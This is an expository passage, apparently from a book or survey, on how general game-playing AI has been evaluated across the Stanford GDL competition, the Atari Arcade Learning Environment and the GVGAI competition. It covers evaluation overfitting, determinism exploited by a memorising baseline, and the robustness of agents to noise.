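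CadiaPlayer also recorded which moves had done well in earlier simulations and favoured them in later ones. Genesereth and Björnsson call the new method's effect dramatic, and by 2013 almost every general game player used some version of it. The organisers had also begun to stage a match between each year's winner and a human. The human won the first match, and the programs won all the others up to 2012, when CadiaPlayer beat Chris Welty. Although there were only a few of these wins, they are better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's, because the programs' makers could not prepare for the particular game.

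Monte Carlo tree search also helps with the attribution problem, because a basic Monte Carlo program has no evaluation function for people to fill with their own knowledge. It does assume that the results of nearly random games are some guide to good play. Łańcucki notes that the method is generally unsuitable for single-player puzzles. If only one long sequence of moves solves a puzzle, random play will almost never find it, and every move will look equally bad.

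### The race to simulate faster

A program that relies on simulations plays better when it can run more of them. Suppose one move wins 55% of simulated games in the long run and another wins 50%. After 100 simulations of each, the worse move will look better by chance about a quarter of the time. After 7,400 of each, this will practically never happen.

Simulation was slow because GDL is a logic language. At each step of a simulated game, a program had to prove which moves were legal and which facts would be true next. Several teams wrote compilers that translated a game's rules into an ordinary computer program before play began. Łańcucki's compiler produced C++ code that ran 1.28 to 74 times as fast as a standard logic engine, depending on the game.

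Other teams used propositional networks, which represent the rules as a circuit with a separate switch for each fact that could be true. Tic-tac-toe needs 29 switches, three for each of the nine squares (X, O or blank) and two for whose turn it is. The rule for when a player may mark a square has variables for the player, row and column. In the network it becomes 18 rules without variables, so the program no longer has to search for values that fit. The circuits are very fast, but for complicated games they can become too large to build.

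A program can also save time by detecting structure in a game. Genesereth and Björnsson cite "hodgepodge", which combines several ordinary games into one. If a player has ten moves in each of two games and must move in both, it faces 100 combinations per turn, or 100 million sequences over four turns. A program that detects that the two games are independent can search them separately, with 10,000 sequences in each. As of 2013, no program had done this effectively in competition.

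WoodStock, the 2016 winner, did exploit structure, using constraint programming and symmetry detection, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019). Constraint programming treats the rules as conditions that a solution must satisfy together, and symmetry detection avoids analysing equivalent positions separately. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the nine opening moves reduce to three: a corner, the middle of a side, and the centre.

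### What entrants could prepare for

Entrants could still prepare for the kinds of games they expected. Genesereth and Björnsson write that the organisers often used variants of existing board games, such as checkers on a cylinder or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. An entrant could therefore do well with heuristics that suit board games. At least one winner, Fluxplayer, was tuned to the organisers' games. Its fuzzy logic had a parameter that ideally would have been set separately for each game, but Schiffel and Thielscher fixed it at a value that seemed to work well with most of the games on Stanford's website. Nobody has measured how much this helped in 2006.

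Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone (2006), in *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player*, describe how the program they entered in 2005 detects boards in scrambled rules. It first looks for anything that puts objects in order. If the rules contain "tcsh pico cpio", "tcsh cpio grep" and so on, each line links one word to the next, so "tcsh" must mean something like "is followed by". The program then treats every kind of fact with three arguments as a possible board, where two arguments give the square and the third gives its contents. It plays random moves to check that no square ever holds two things at once. If an object is never in more than one place, the program classes it as a piece. It can then count pieces or measure the distances between them.

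This program reached the last three of nine, and Fluxplayer won the following year with a broader version of the technique. The detector could find boards even when the names were scrambled. It also works on board games that did not exist when it was written, so it is more general than a store of openings for one game. But it relies on knowledge about board games and would not help in a competition whose games had no boards.

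Kuhlmann and colleagues avoided assuming that more of a quantity is better by having their program try both maximising and minimising each one. This suited "Nothello", a version of Othello in which the player with fewer discs wins. In a test after the competition, a player that minimised its discs won all 15 matches against one without a heuristic. The researchers acknowledged that they had picked this heuristic from the program's list themselves, using their knowledge of the game, because automatic selection was still an unsolved problem. The result shows that the program could find a useful quantity, but not that it would have selected it without their help.

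Kowalski and Szykuła's *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* discusses an experiment that matched a simple minimax program against two advanced GDL players, one of them Sancho, in four chess-like games. The simple program knew the game's board and pieces from the start and had learned piece values from experience. It won easily in many of the tests. The programs ran on different computers, which weakens the comparison, but the result suggests that even a champion did not extract everything from the rules that a person would see at a glance.

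### Could a program recognise a game it knew?

A program could in principle go further and identify the exact game despite the scrambling. Kuhlmann and Stone (2007) showed how in *Graph-Based Domain Mapping for Transfer Learning in General Games*. Their program draws the rules as a graph, with a node for every term and arrows from each term to its arguments. The graph records where each word or variable recurs, but not the word itself. Kuhlmann and Stone sketch a proof that two graphs have the same shape exactly when the descriptions differ only in their names and the order of their rules.

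The program also recognised variants of games it knew. It prepared altered graphs of each game in advance, for example with a larger board, a reversed goal or board edges joined to form a cylinder. Checking a new game against about 100 games took at most 27 seconds, which would fit into a 90-second start clock. The method fails when a variant changes too many rules at once, such as Chinese checkers with four players instead of three.

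Kuhlmann and Stone wanted programs to reuse what they had learned themselves, as the organisers had hoped. In their tests, a program with experience of one game usually started better in a variant, but the experience could also hurt its play. A program that had practised a miniature chess game on a 3 × 3 board started better on a 4 × 4 board, but for a while fell behind one that had learned the larger game from scratch.

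The same method would let a team build a "big switch" for 100 games that worked despite the scrambling. Kuhlmann and Stone report laboratory experiments but no use in competition, so this loophole is only a possibility. The game rules a team would need were available, however. In December 2013 Andrew Rose, who would win the next competition with Sancho, the program he made with Steve Draper, asked on a developers' forum which games past tournaments had used and where to get their rules. Another user, alandau (2013), replied that most of the games from the Stanford tournaments were in two public repositories.

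Studying past games is legitimate, but a stored solution would rarely have helped. Thielscher writes in *General Game Playing in AI Research and Education* that games were rarely repeated, if at all. The repositories were more useful as a sample of the kinds of games the organisers favoured, and anyone could use them to test and tune a program.

### Hardware, networks and the wording of rules

The competition set no limit on computing power. Kuhlmann and colleagues used almost 200 helper processes in 2005, but they had only about two dozen heuristics to divide among them, so many helpers duplicated each other's work. Kowalski and Szykuła mention a game between a program on a single laptop and one on a cluster of computers. The effect of this loophole on the results is hard to estimate.

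The programs ran on their teams' own machines and sent moves over the internet. To allow for delays, they usually replied a few seconds early. This lost them significant thinking time when they had only 15 seconds for a move, and teams far from the Game Manager lost more. A network fault cut Kuhlmann's program off from its servers in Texas, so it could not fully take part in the 2005 final.

How an author writes the rules can matter even more. In the board game Amazons, a player moves a queen and then shoots an arrow that blocks a square. An author can write this as one move or as two consecutive moves. Kowalski and Szykuła report that the same type of GDL engine simulated 4 games a second with the first version and 365 with the second. A program that relies on simulations will be much stronger in the second version, even though people would call both versions the same game.

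The wording of a game's rules also affects programs that build evaluation functions. Clune's program looked for useful quantities among the expressions in the rules, on the theory that a concise description will mention what matters most, so it relied on the rule writer's judgment of what matters. Schiffel and Thielscher acknowledge that Fluxplayer could give different values to two logically equivalent formulas. Nobody has shown that this sensitivity to wording changed the winner of a competition.

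### Is a faster rule engine generality or engineering?

By 2013, several of the most successful entrants were hobbyists. On the same forum, alandau thought the hobbyists had done better on average than the academic groups, possibly because they were professional software developers. Kowalski and Szykuła describe fast rule processing as crucial to success in tournaments. If so, the competition may have rewarded good programming more than progress in artificial intelligence.

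The argument for calling a fast engine general is that, unlike task-specific engineering, it works for games its author has never seen. Of the 270 game descriptions Łańcucki tested, 253 met his compiler's requirements without changes. Finding an efficient form for unfamiliar rules is also a kind of analysis, and the program does it without human help after the match has started.

A faster engine, however, does not change a program's method. A program that would sacrifice all its pieces at 100 simulations a second may avoid this at 7,400, but only because it searches further. The engine also works only with GDL, so it would be worthless in a game that came without written rules, whereas a person who is good at learning games could still use some of that skill.

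Both answers are right, because they concern different claims. A win with a fast engine is evidence that the program can play unfamiliar GDL games well, since the engine is part of that ability, but it is poor evidence that the winner has a better method of choosing moves than the loser. One could test the second claim by running both programs on the same engine with the same number of simulated moves per turn. This would also solve Pell's problem of comparing different computers, at least for programs that work by simulation. The Stanford competition never separated method from speed, so its list of winners reflects advances in both.

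### Ludii and the choice of what to reveal

The 2016 competition was the last. Research on GDL had grown quickly until about then, but the language was hard to use. Anyone describing a game had to define the board and even arithmetic from scratch each time, and complex games were often too slow to play. Piette and colleagues count 4,392 tokens (words and symbols) in a GDL description of chess, against 186 in Ludii, a system that researchers at Maastricht University were developing to model the world's traditional strategy games.

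Ludii builds games from "ludemes", ready-made concepts such as a chessboard or a sliding move. This gives every entrant the knowledge that GDL players had to infer from scrambled rules. Programs don't have to detect boards, so they can no longer show that they can work out for themselves what a board is.

Researchers disagreed about Ludii's speed. Piette and colleagues reported that it ran most games faster than Regular Boardgames, a rival system. In Connect-4, for example, they measured 94,077 simulated games a second for Ludii and 84,124 for Regular Boardgames. Kowalski and Szykuła repeated the comparison with a later version of Ludii and, for the same game, measured 63,427 for Ludii and 190,171 for Regular Boardgames. They also found that only 5 of the 14 games had fully equivalent rules in the two systems. A newer comparison by Ludii's developers mostly matched Kowalski and Szykuła's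 results.

In *Ludii as a Competition Platform*, Stephenson, Piette and colleagues (2019) planned to hold many competitions, each with a different combination of conditions. The games could be known in advance, drawn from a public collection without notice, or entirely new. Programs could get the rules, a forward model or neither. They could have no time to learn, or up to a couple of days to learn from the same games or similar ones. If the organisers supplied a forward model, programs would no longer gain an advantage from faster rule engines, since they would all use the same one.

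These plans allowed human help but wrote much of it into the rules of each contest. In one proposed format, a league lasting several months, teams might adjust their programs between games to suit the next opponent. In another, each competitor would contribute a game to the test set and try to design it so that its own program would play it better than the other competitors' programs.

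## Atari games and tuning to the test, 2008 to 2018

Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn what to do by trial and error, usually without being given the rules or a forward model. At each step, the program gets an observation, such as a picture of a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment (the game or other setting the program acts in) responds with a new observation and a number called the reward, such as the points just scored. The program's way of choosing actions is called its policy. The program learns by changing its policy to collect more reward over an episode, one run from start to finish. Learning is hard because a reward may come long after the action that earned it, and because a program that never tries unpromising actions may never find the best ones.

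A program that starts with no knowledge and ends up playing well has learned something, but that doesn't solve the attribution problem, because researchers learn too. They usually test on public simulators, which they can run as often as they like, so they may know an environment thoroughly before their program first runs in it.

### How to win Mountain Car without learning

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Researchers have long known the best policy. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) describes a hypothetical "learning algorithm" that follows this policy from the first episode. No other program could beat it at Mountain Car, although it can't learn and would fail at almost anything else.

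Published methods are less blatant than this, but every method has settings, such as how fast it revises its estimates and how often it tries a random action. A researcher can run hundreds of combinations and publish the one that scored best, and readers will not see how many were tried.

The 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition covered six problems. Its organisers, who included Whiteson and Tanner, redesigned the evaluation to encourage robust learning methods (Whiteson, Tanner and White, *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition*, 2010). For a typical event, they defined a family of related environments, released a few for practice, and ran the final on others drawn at random from the same family. They kept the definition of the family secret until the competition ended. This was close to running Pell's game generator with hidden settings.

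The organisers also guarded against tuning to the public leaderboard. In the Tetris event, entrants earned their leaderboard scores on ten hidden versions of the game and their final scores on ten different ones (Tanner, 2008, *First Dump of the Secret Code*). A team that kept adjusting its program to climb the leaderboard was therefore adjusting it to versions that would not count in the final.

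The helicopter event shows what kind of program could win under these rules. Programs had to keep a simulated helicopter hovering near a fixed point in an unknown wind of up to 5 metres a second along each of two axes. Entrants received ten sample winds. The final had 15 runs of 1,000 episodes each, with a new wind for each run, and a crash carried a very large points penalty.

The winning team prepared ten specialist controllers, one for each sample wind. At the start of each run, its program tried each one for a single episode, then used the best for the remaining 990. Every rival lost at least a hundred times as many points. The program was a version of the "big switch", except that it picked the specialist by trying them all instead of by recognising the game. It adapted to winds the team had never seen, as the organisers had asked, but nearly all the learning took place before the competition.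 The team also had help with that learning from a safe controller supplied with the competition software and a network layout designed by human experts.

In the 2009 event, the wind rose and fell during the flight. The team's old method crashed the helicopter in about one in ten runs on the new practice winds. The researchers entered a more elaborate program, which also learned a model of the helicopter from its first flights. It did best in 19 of the 20 test runs but crashed in the other and finished second.

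### What evaluation overfitting means

Two years later, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) defined the problem exactly in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. Evaluation overfitting occurs when an algorithm performs well in a test but not in the target distribution, which is the range of conditions the test is supposed to represent, each weighted by its likelihood.

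By this definition, whether a program is overfitted depends on what its score is meant to show. The 2008 winner was very well fitted to hovering in a steady wind, but the 2009 tests count against any claim that its victory showed it could learn to fly in any weather. Whiteson and colleagues think it is always good to fit a program to its target, even a narrow one, and always bad to fit it to the test at the target's expense.

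The best-known kind of overfitting is data overfitting, in which what a program has learned suits the examples it saw but fails on new ones. For reinforcement learning, the 2011 paper is more concerned with environment overfitting, in which the learning algorithm itself suits the test environment. Fresh data doesn't prevent this, because a simulator supplies unlimited data, and with enough of it the designer can remove almost all uncertainty about the test in advance. Most of this bias is unintentional, but the paper looks for tests that would work even if designers cared only about their scores.

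The remedy is to test on what the paper calls a generalized environment, G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of each. For every trial, the evaluator draws a new environment from Θ according to μ. In the helicopter event, Θ was the set of possible winds, and μ made them all equally likely.

If G is open, designers can draw as many practice environments from it as they like, and researchers can compare results from different years. But G may be only a rough guess at the real target, and designers can then tailor their programs to the errors in the guess. If G is secret, designers get only a fixed set of samples, and a neutral party has to run the test. Secrecy gives better protection against tailoring, but only while it lasts. In July 2008 Tanner posted the competition's generators and parameter values online for anyone to use in research, so they could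 no longer serve as a secret test.

An experiment in the 2011 paper shows that tests on a single environment can miss a program's ability to adapt. Many learning programs divide each measurement, such as the car's position, into a grid of cells, and the programmer has to set the range the grid covers. Whiteson and colleagues wrote a program that stretches its grid whenever a value falls outside it. This ability is worthless on ordinary Mountain Car, because the programmer can look up the range. So the researchers generated variants of Mountain Car and two other standard problems by shifting, scaling or distorting the measurements. They tuned the programs on 25 variants of each problem and tested them on 100 others.

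The stretching program did much better than one with a fixed grid wide enough for every variant. It did about as well as a third program, the "cheater", which was given the correct range each time. The researchers admit that they designed the variants to favour the stretching program, so its success is weak evidence of how useful the method would be elsewhere. But the comparison helps explain the common complaint that benchmarks give a program no credit for adapting to an environment if programmers can adapt its rivals themselves.

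### Fifty games to play once

When researchers generate a family of test games, they have to decide what varies, and they tend to vary what interests them. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) avoided this by using games from outside artificial intelligence. The games came from the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console with more than 500 original titles. Their designers wanted to entertain people and had no stake in any theory of learning.

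The Arcade Learning Environment connects a program to an emulator, software that imitates the Atari console. The program receives the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and can choose among 18 joystick actions. The reward is usually the change in the score. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge Pell's influence on general game playing, but their programs get no logical description of the game, so there are no rules to search for boards and no names to scramble.

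Bellemare and colleagues also proposed that researchers develop and tune their methods on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders), then test them on 50 others, ideally only once, and make no changes afterwards. To choose the 50, they started from Wikipedia's list of 381 Atari games, kept the 123 that met conditions such as having their own page and a single-player mode, and picked at random from those.

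DISCO, one of the five methods, would have looked like a respectable general method if the researchers had reported only the tuning games. It tried to detect objects on the screen and sort them into classes, such as cars and chickens in Freeway. It did reasonably well on the five tuning games and much worse on the rest. In Asterix, a tuning game, it scored 755, against 987 for the best of the other methods. In Zaxxon, a test game, it scored 70, against 3,365.

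DISCO and two of the other methods still relied on some human help. They needed sample screens from each game to identify the background. To collect these screens, the researchers followed a human player's moves for a random number of steps and then let the program act at random. The samples therefore included parts of the games that random play alone might never have reached.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that later researchers did not consistently separate the games used for tuning from those used for testing. Some chose their settings using all the games, and some chose different settings for each game. The standard suite had only about 60 games, and papers reported a score for every one.

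The split would have been hard to preserve even if every team had followed it and tested its method only once, because hundreds of teams were reading each other's results and building on whatever did well. Suppose ten methods are equally good at Atari-like games in general, but their averages on the test games differ by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest scorer will typically look almost 8 points better than it is, and other researchers will copy it. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, Togelius (2016) blames the benchmark itself. The supply of Atari games is finite and everyone has access to them, so designers can tune a whole system to the games they know they will train on.

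### One recipe, 49 players

The most famous result on these games came from DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN). In 2013 a first version played seven games and beat an expert human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. The 2015 version reached human level or better in 29 of 49 games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

DQN is a neural network that takes in recent screens and estimates how much reward will follow each joystick action. It learns by comparing each estimate with a slightly later one. Suppose it estimates 5 for an action, takes it, scores 1 point, and estimates 6 for the best action in the new position. If it weights future points at 90%, the updated value of the first action is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so training raises the first estimate from 5 toward 6.4. A second copy of the network, which changes less often, supplies the later estimates to keep learning stable. DQN also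 stores its past experience and learns from it in random order, because successive screens are too similar.

DeepMind used the same architecture and settings for all 49 games. Nobody wrote an evaluation function for Breakout or told the program that the small moving square was a ball. This was an advance on Deep Blue, whose makers had shaped thousands of features by hand.

DeepMind trained a new network for each game, producing 49 separate players. The usual amount of training, 200 million frames, is about 38 days of continuous play. The network trained on Breakout had learned nothing about Pong. Together the players resemble Hernández-Orallo's bundle of specialists, except that a single program produced them all. This is good evidence that the learning method is general across Atari games, but no evidence that any of the trained players is.

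People also made a number of choices that the headline result leaves out. Machado and colleagues describe the main ones:

- Frame skipping: the program chooses an action only every few frames and repeats it in between. With a skip of four, it makes 15 decisions a second instead of 60, which makes the learning problem simpler.
- Frame pooling: the software merges two successive frames, because the console drew some objects only on every other frame and relied on the slow fading of old television screens to hide it.
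- Frame stacking: the network sees several recent frames at once, so that it can tell which way things are moving.
- Reward clipping: every reward becomes −1, 0 or 1. This lets one group of settings work in games with very different scoring, but the program can no longer tell a 10-point target from a 200-point one.
- End-of-life signals: during training, an episode ended whenever the player lost a life. This can teach a program to avoid dying, which the score alone may not, though later work found that it can also hurt performance.
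- Choice of the final player: DeepMind tested the network regularly during training and reported results for the best version, so a player that later got much worse would still have received credit for its peak.

These choices are domain knowledge about the Atari family, much like Metagamer's general principles for chess-like games, and none of them specifies how to play a particular game. Frame stacking would be useful in almost any video game, while frame pooling handles a quirk of one console.

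The scores also do not show what was new about DQN, which was that it learned its own features from the screen. Machado and colleagues compared it on 60 games with an older kind of learner that used features designed by hand. Each won in the same number of games, although DQN was ahead in fewer than a fifth of them after the first 10 million frames.

### A player that memorises

The original console had no source of random numbers, and the emulator was deterministic. Each game always started in the same state, and the same joystick actions always led to the same result. A program could therefore do well by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it, without reacting to the screen.

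Some of the benchmark's creators wrote a program, the Brute, to exploit this. It keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and the points each one earned. It plays the best sequence it has found, with an occasional random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

To remove the advantage, Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions". On every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the program's new action and repeating the previous one. A player that watches the screen can correct for a slight delay, but a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%.

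They tested the programs on the five original tuning games, with 50 million frames of training. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
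| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by 96% in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's fell by 11% in Asterix and did not fall in Space Invaders. DQN had evidently learned to respond to the game, which the test without randomness could not show.

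DeepMind had already tried to discourage memorising by starting each test game with a random number of idle steps. This changes only the starting position, and the rest of the game is still deterministic. In Freeway it has no effect. Replacing some of the program's actions with random ones would disturb the whole game, but it can penalise good players unfairly. In Q\*bert, for instance, one wrong jump sends the character off the edge of a pyramid. Under sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the player's previous action, a careful player can avoid this by releasing the joystick before the character reaches the edge.

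The Brute contains no knowledge of Atari games. Its high scores came from a feature of the test that most other problems lack, not from the kind of human help that Pell worried about. A small change to the environment revealed this while hardly affecting the other programs. A rule against hand-coded knowledge would not have revealed it.

### Where Atari play stands now

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual suite, and researchers have since turned to games in which progress has been slow. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tests a program called Wayfarer on ten such games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need thousands of actions to earn its first reward. The test addresses several gaps in the early experiments by using sticky actions, allowing all 18 joystick actions and giving the program no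 information about lives. Another project, *JAXtari* (2026), has rebuilt the Arcade Learning Environment to make it faster and its games easier to modify.

Even under the better rules, researchers know in advance which ten games a program like Wayfarer will face and how earlier programs failed at them. Togelius concluded that a program's designer should not know the test problems, and he helped set up a competition on games that only the organisers had seen.

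## Video games kept secret from entrants: the GVGAI competition from 2014

The organisers of the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) had already seen task-specific engineering come to dominate a simulated car-racing competition. In its early years, the leading programs used artificial evolution to train a neural network that kept the car on the track. In later years, according to Togelius, most of the best programs did this with hand-written code and used learning only for the shape of the track. The driving improved, but researchers learned less and less about artificial intelligence from it. GVGAI, which started in 2014, therefore tested programs on games that entrants had never seen. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the founding idea that the best way to stop researchers from relying on game-specific engineering is to make it impossible.

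### Simulating a game without knowing its rules

The games resemble the arcade games of the early 1980s, and some are versions of Pac-Man, Space Invaders or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each is written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), and its description has four parts. The first lists the kinds of object and how each one moves. The second defines the effects of collisions. In Butterflies, where the player has to catch every butterfly before all the cocoons are open, a player who touches a butterfly removes it and earns 2 points, and a butterfly that touches a cocoon releases more butterflies. The third part sets the conditions for winning and losing. The fourth links each kind of object to a typed character, so a level can be drawn as a small grid of characters.

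A GVGAI player gets a simulator, or forward model, instead of the rules from which a Stanford player had to build its own. It can copy the current state, try an action and see one possible result, as often as time allows. It also learns the score, its own position and the positions of the other objects. Each kind of object is identified only by a number, so a program can't search for a name such as "butterfly".

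Programs had one second to prepare and 40 milliseconds for each move. A reply up to 10 milliseconds late counted as doing nothing, and a slower one disqualified the program. Nelson (2016), in *Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus*, found that the organisers' example program, a plain Monte Carlo tree search, could run about 30 simulations in 40 milliseconds. All entries used the same forward model and ran on the organisers' server, so nobody could win with a larger computer or a faster rule engine, as they could in the Stanford competition.

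The organisers divided the games into sets of ten, with five levels per game:

| Set | What entrants could see | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The games, their rules and their levels | Unlimited |
| Validation | Neither the games nor their names | A ranking on the website after each submission |
| Test | Nothing | The final result, after the deadline |

Entrants could submit to the validation set as often as they liked, so the final used separate games, as the 2008 Tetris event had done. *The 2016 Two-Player GVGAI Competition* (Gaina, Couëtoux and colleagues, 2017) describes how the first contest's validation games became training games for the next contest, while its test games became the new validation games. The organisers had to keep producing new games, and students at the IT University of Copenhagen designed some of them as coursework.

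As Togelius concludes, entrants couldn't tune their software to any particular game, but they could prepare for VGDL games in general. They knew that every game would take place on a flat grid, that things would happen when objects touched, and that the player would have at most four directions and a "use" button.

### The first winner, and why win rates are hard to compare

Adrien Couëtoux's program OLETS won the 2014 competition, which had 14 submissions. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search values a position by averaging all the simulations that pass through it, including those where the player later blunders, while OLETS gives more weight to the best continuation. Suppose ten simulations reach a position. Four stop there, with a combined score of 8, and six continue. If the best continuation is worth 5, OLETS values the position at 8/10 + 6/10 × 5 = 3.8. If the six that continued scored 2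 on average, the ordinary method would value it at 2. OLETS also uses no random play and takes the score directly from the last position it reaches.

*General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2016) reports that the winners of the 2014 and 2015 contests won only about half their games on average. The example program, which the organisers supplied only as a starting point, came third in 2014 with wins in about 32% of its games.

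A program may win less often on secret games than on known ones because of evaluation overfitting, or because the secret games are harder. The example program's win rate fell by 20 percentage points from 2014, to 12% in the last contest of 2015, where it came 31st. Nelson attributes its decline to harder games as well as better rivals. Nobody had tuned the program to win in 2014, so a fall this large can happen without overfitting. A fair comparison would have to run an untuned program on both sets of games and subtract its fall in win rate from each entrant's.

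### Thirty times more thinking

The games might have been hard only because the programs had so little time per move. Nelson tested this by running the example program on all 62 games that were public in April 2016. He varied the number of simulations per move from 1 to 1,024, or from about one-thirtieth of the competition's allowance to about 30 times that allowance.

At the competition's speed, the program won about 22% of its games. The rate rose to 26% at around 256 simulations and then stopped rising. More computing time also changed how the program lost. With the most time, it died or otherwise lost outright in only 22% of games, and in the remaining 52% it survived but lost when the game clock ran out.

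The program looked only ten moves ahead. If it had to fetch a key 15 steps away and the score didn't change before then, none of its simulations would reach the key, whether it ran 30 or 1,000. It needed some reason to walk towards the key before it knew what the key did. People who play video games have such a reason, because they expect objects to be there for a purpose.

Entrants wrote expectations of this kind into their programs, which helped much more than extra time did. Dennis Soemers of Maastricht University added several improvements to tree search, including an evaluation that used knowledge of the game's objects. Together, the improvements raised the average win rate over 60 games by 17 percentage points, according to a 2018 survey by Perez-Liebana and colleagues. One version of the resulting program, MaastCTS2, won a contest in 2016.

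### What the interface gave away

GVGAI hid the names of objects but sorted them into categories: characters the player does not control, fixed objects, movable objects, resources the player can collect, and portals, which serve as entrances and exits or produce other objects. The interface therefore supplied a much more detailed analysis of each game before the first move than the Stanford competition did, where teams had to write code to find the pieces in scrambled rules.

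Entrants could attach hand-made rules of thumb to these categories. One of the organisers' simple examples tries to raise the score while moving closer to characters and portals. This works in Butterflies, where the other characters are prey, but is likely to get the player killed in a game where they are monsters. Return42, which won a contest in 2015, scored positions partly by changes in resources and characters, using a formula its makers wrote by hand.

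The categories, like the wording of a GDL game, were the same for every entrant, so they made all the programs look better at interpreting new games than they were. Perez-Liebana and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in the 2018 survey: researchers choose what their programs learn using their knowledge of existing games, such as that some objects are good and others bad, and a new game may need features nobody has thought of.

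### Does a portfolio count as general?

The most successful programs combined several algorithms and chose between them. YOLOBOT, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, won four of the eight single-player planning contests between 2014 and 2018. *Informed Hybrid Game Tree Search* (Joppen, Moneke and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a hybrid that selects its strategy based on the game dynamics it observes.

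YOLOBOT first lists the nearest reachable object of each type. It then uses the forward model to try the same action several times from the same state. If the results are always the same, it treats the game as deterministic and finds a route to an object with best-first search, which always extends the most promising plan found so far. If the results differ, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which handles chance better. Return42 makes the same distinction but uses different algorithms from YOLOBOT's in both cases.

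YOLOBOT tests each game during play, without human help, for a property that every game either has or lacks, including games that do not exist yet. The "big switch" is somewhat similar, but it starts a specialist for each game it recognises. People also change their approach when they notice that a game involves luck. A learned choice of algorithm can work on new games too. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022) summarises an experiment in which Mendes and colleagues trained a selector on features of 41 GVGAI games and had it pick an algorithm for a game left out of the training. It picked the best one 64% of the time, while always using the single best algorithm would have been right 50% of the time.

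The case against is that people decided which distinctions matter by looking at games of the same family. A program with two methods has nothing to switch to when a game needs a third. Anderson (2019), in a thesis on agents that combine several methods, notes that designers can often easily invent new problems that the agents can't solve but people typically can. He and others had earlier edited GVGAI games to be deceptive, with obvious rewards that led away from the best result. The competition's entrants ranked in a significantly different order on these games than in the contests.

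The two cases are easier to reconcile if we look at what a portfolio uses to choose between its methods. Checking whether the same action always has the same result makes sense in almost any task, so a program that does this has a component that could be useful outside GVGAI. Walking to the nearest object of each type makes sense only where touching objects has an effect. YOLOBOT does both, and we can't tell from its victories how much each contributed.

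### Breaking the forward model

Secret games did not stop entrants from relying on the software that all the games shared. Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, tested this with six programs: the winners of the first four contests, the example tree search, and an example program that evolves sequences of actions. Each played four public games 500 times. The researchers then introduced noise, which replaced the intended action by a random one a quarter of the time. They put it in the game and the forward model together, in the game alone, or in the forward model alone. The table gives the average percentage of wins:

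| Program | No noise | Noise in both | Game only | Forward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 89 | 50 | 40 | 64 |
| YBCriber | 89 | 49 | 47 | 77 |
| Example tree search | 82 | 75 | 69 | 83 |
| Return42 | 82 | 51 | 34 | 38 |
| Example evolution | 78 | 54 | 42 | 57 |
| YOLOBOT | 73 | 54 | 50 | 64 |

Under the competition's points system, the example tree search tied for fourth without noise and came first in all three noisy conditions. When the researchers made a smaller change, reducing the value of points reported by the forward model by 10% for each step ahead, YBCriber's win rate fell from 89% to 56%.

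Pérez-Liébana and colleagues suggest that programs with an element of best-first search handle noise badly because their plans depend on every action working. That can't be the whole explanation, because OLETS has no such element and still lost 49 percentage points with noise in the game alone, more than YOLOBOT did. Perhaps OLETS did badly because it favors the best continuation, which noise often prevents a player from carrying out.

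Under the rules, entrants could reasonably trust the forward model. But the winners' lead over a simple baseline depended on its reliability. The ranking reversed when the controls became unreliable, so it ranks "general" players only for games with reliable controls. The test used four games, chosen partly because the programs usually won them, which is too few to estimate how often such reversals would happen.

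### Taking the forward model away

In 2017 the organisers added a learning track without a forward model. Programs had five minutes to practise on three levels of each game, then played two other levels ten times each. A very simple learning program won. YOLOBOT also entered, using its own collision model in place of the official forward model. It did poorly, which its makers blamed on the collision model.

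In 2018 the organisers loosened the rules. They published the three games and two levels of each, kept three more levels of each secret, and let entrants train for as long as they wanted. Only two programs entered, both from the same group. The winner trained for 48 hours, but its scores were still hard to tell apart from those of random play. In the third game, for example, it scored 2, 3 and 2 on the secret levels, while random play averaged 3.5, 0.7 and 2.7.

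The organisers also ran DQN, the kind of network DeepMind had used on Atari games. On one secret level of the first game, DQN scored 61.5 and OLETS, which still had the forward model, scored 41.7. On the other two levels, DQN scored −1 and 0.3, and OLETS scored 48.6 and 3.1. The level where DQN did well was very similar to one it had trained on. A test on that level alone would have made DQN look like the better player.

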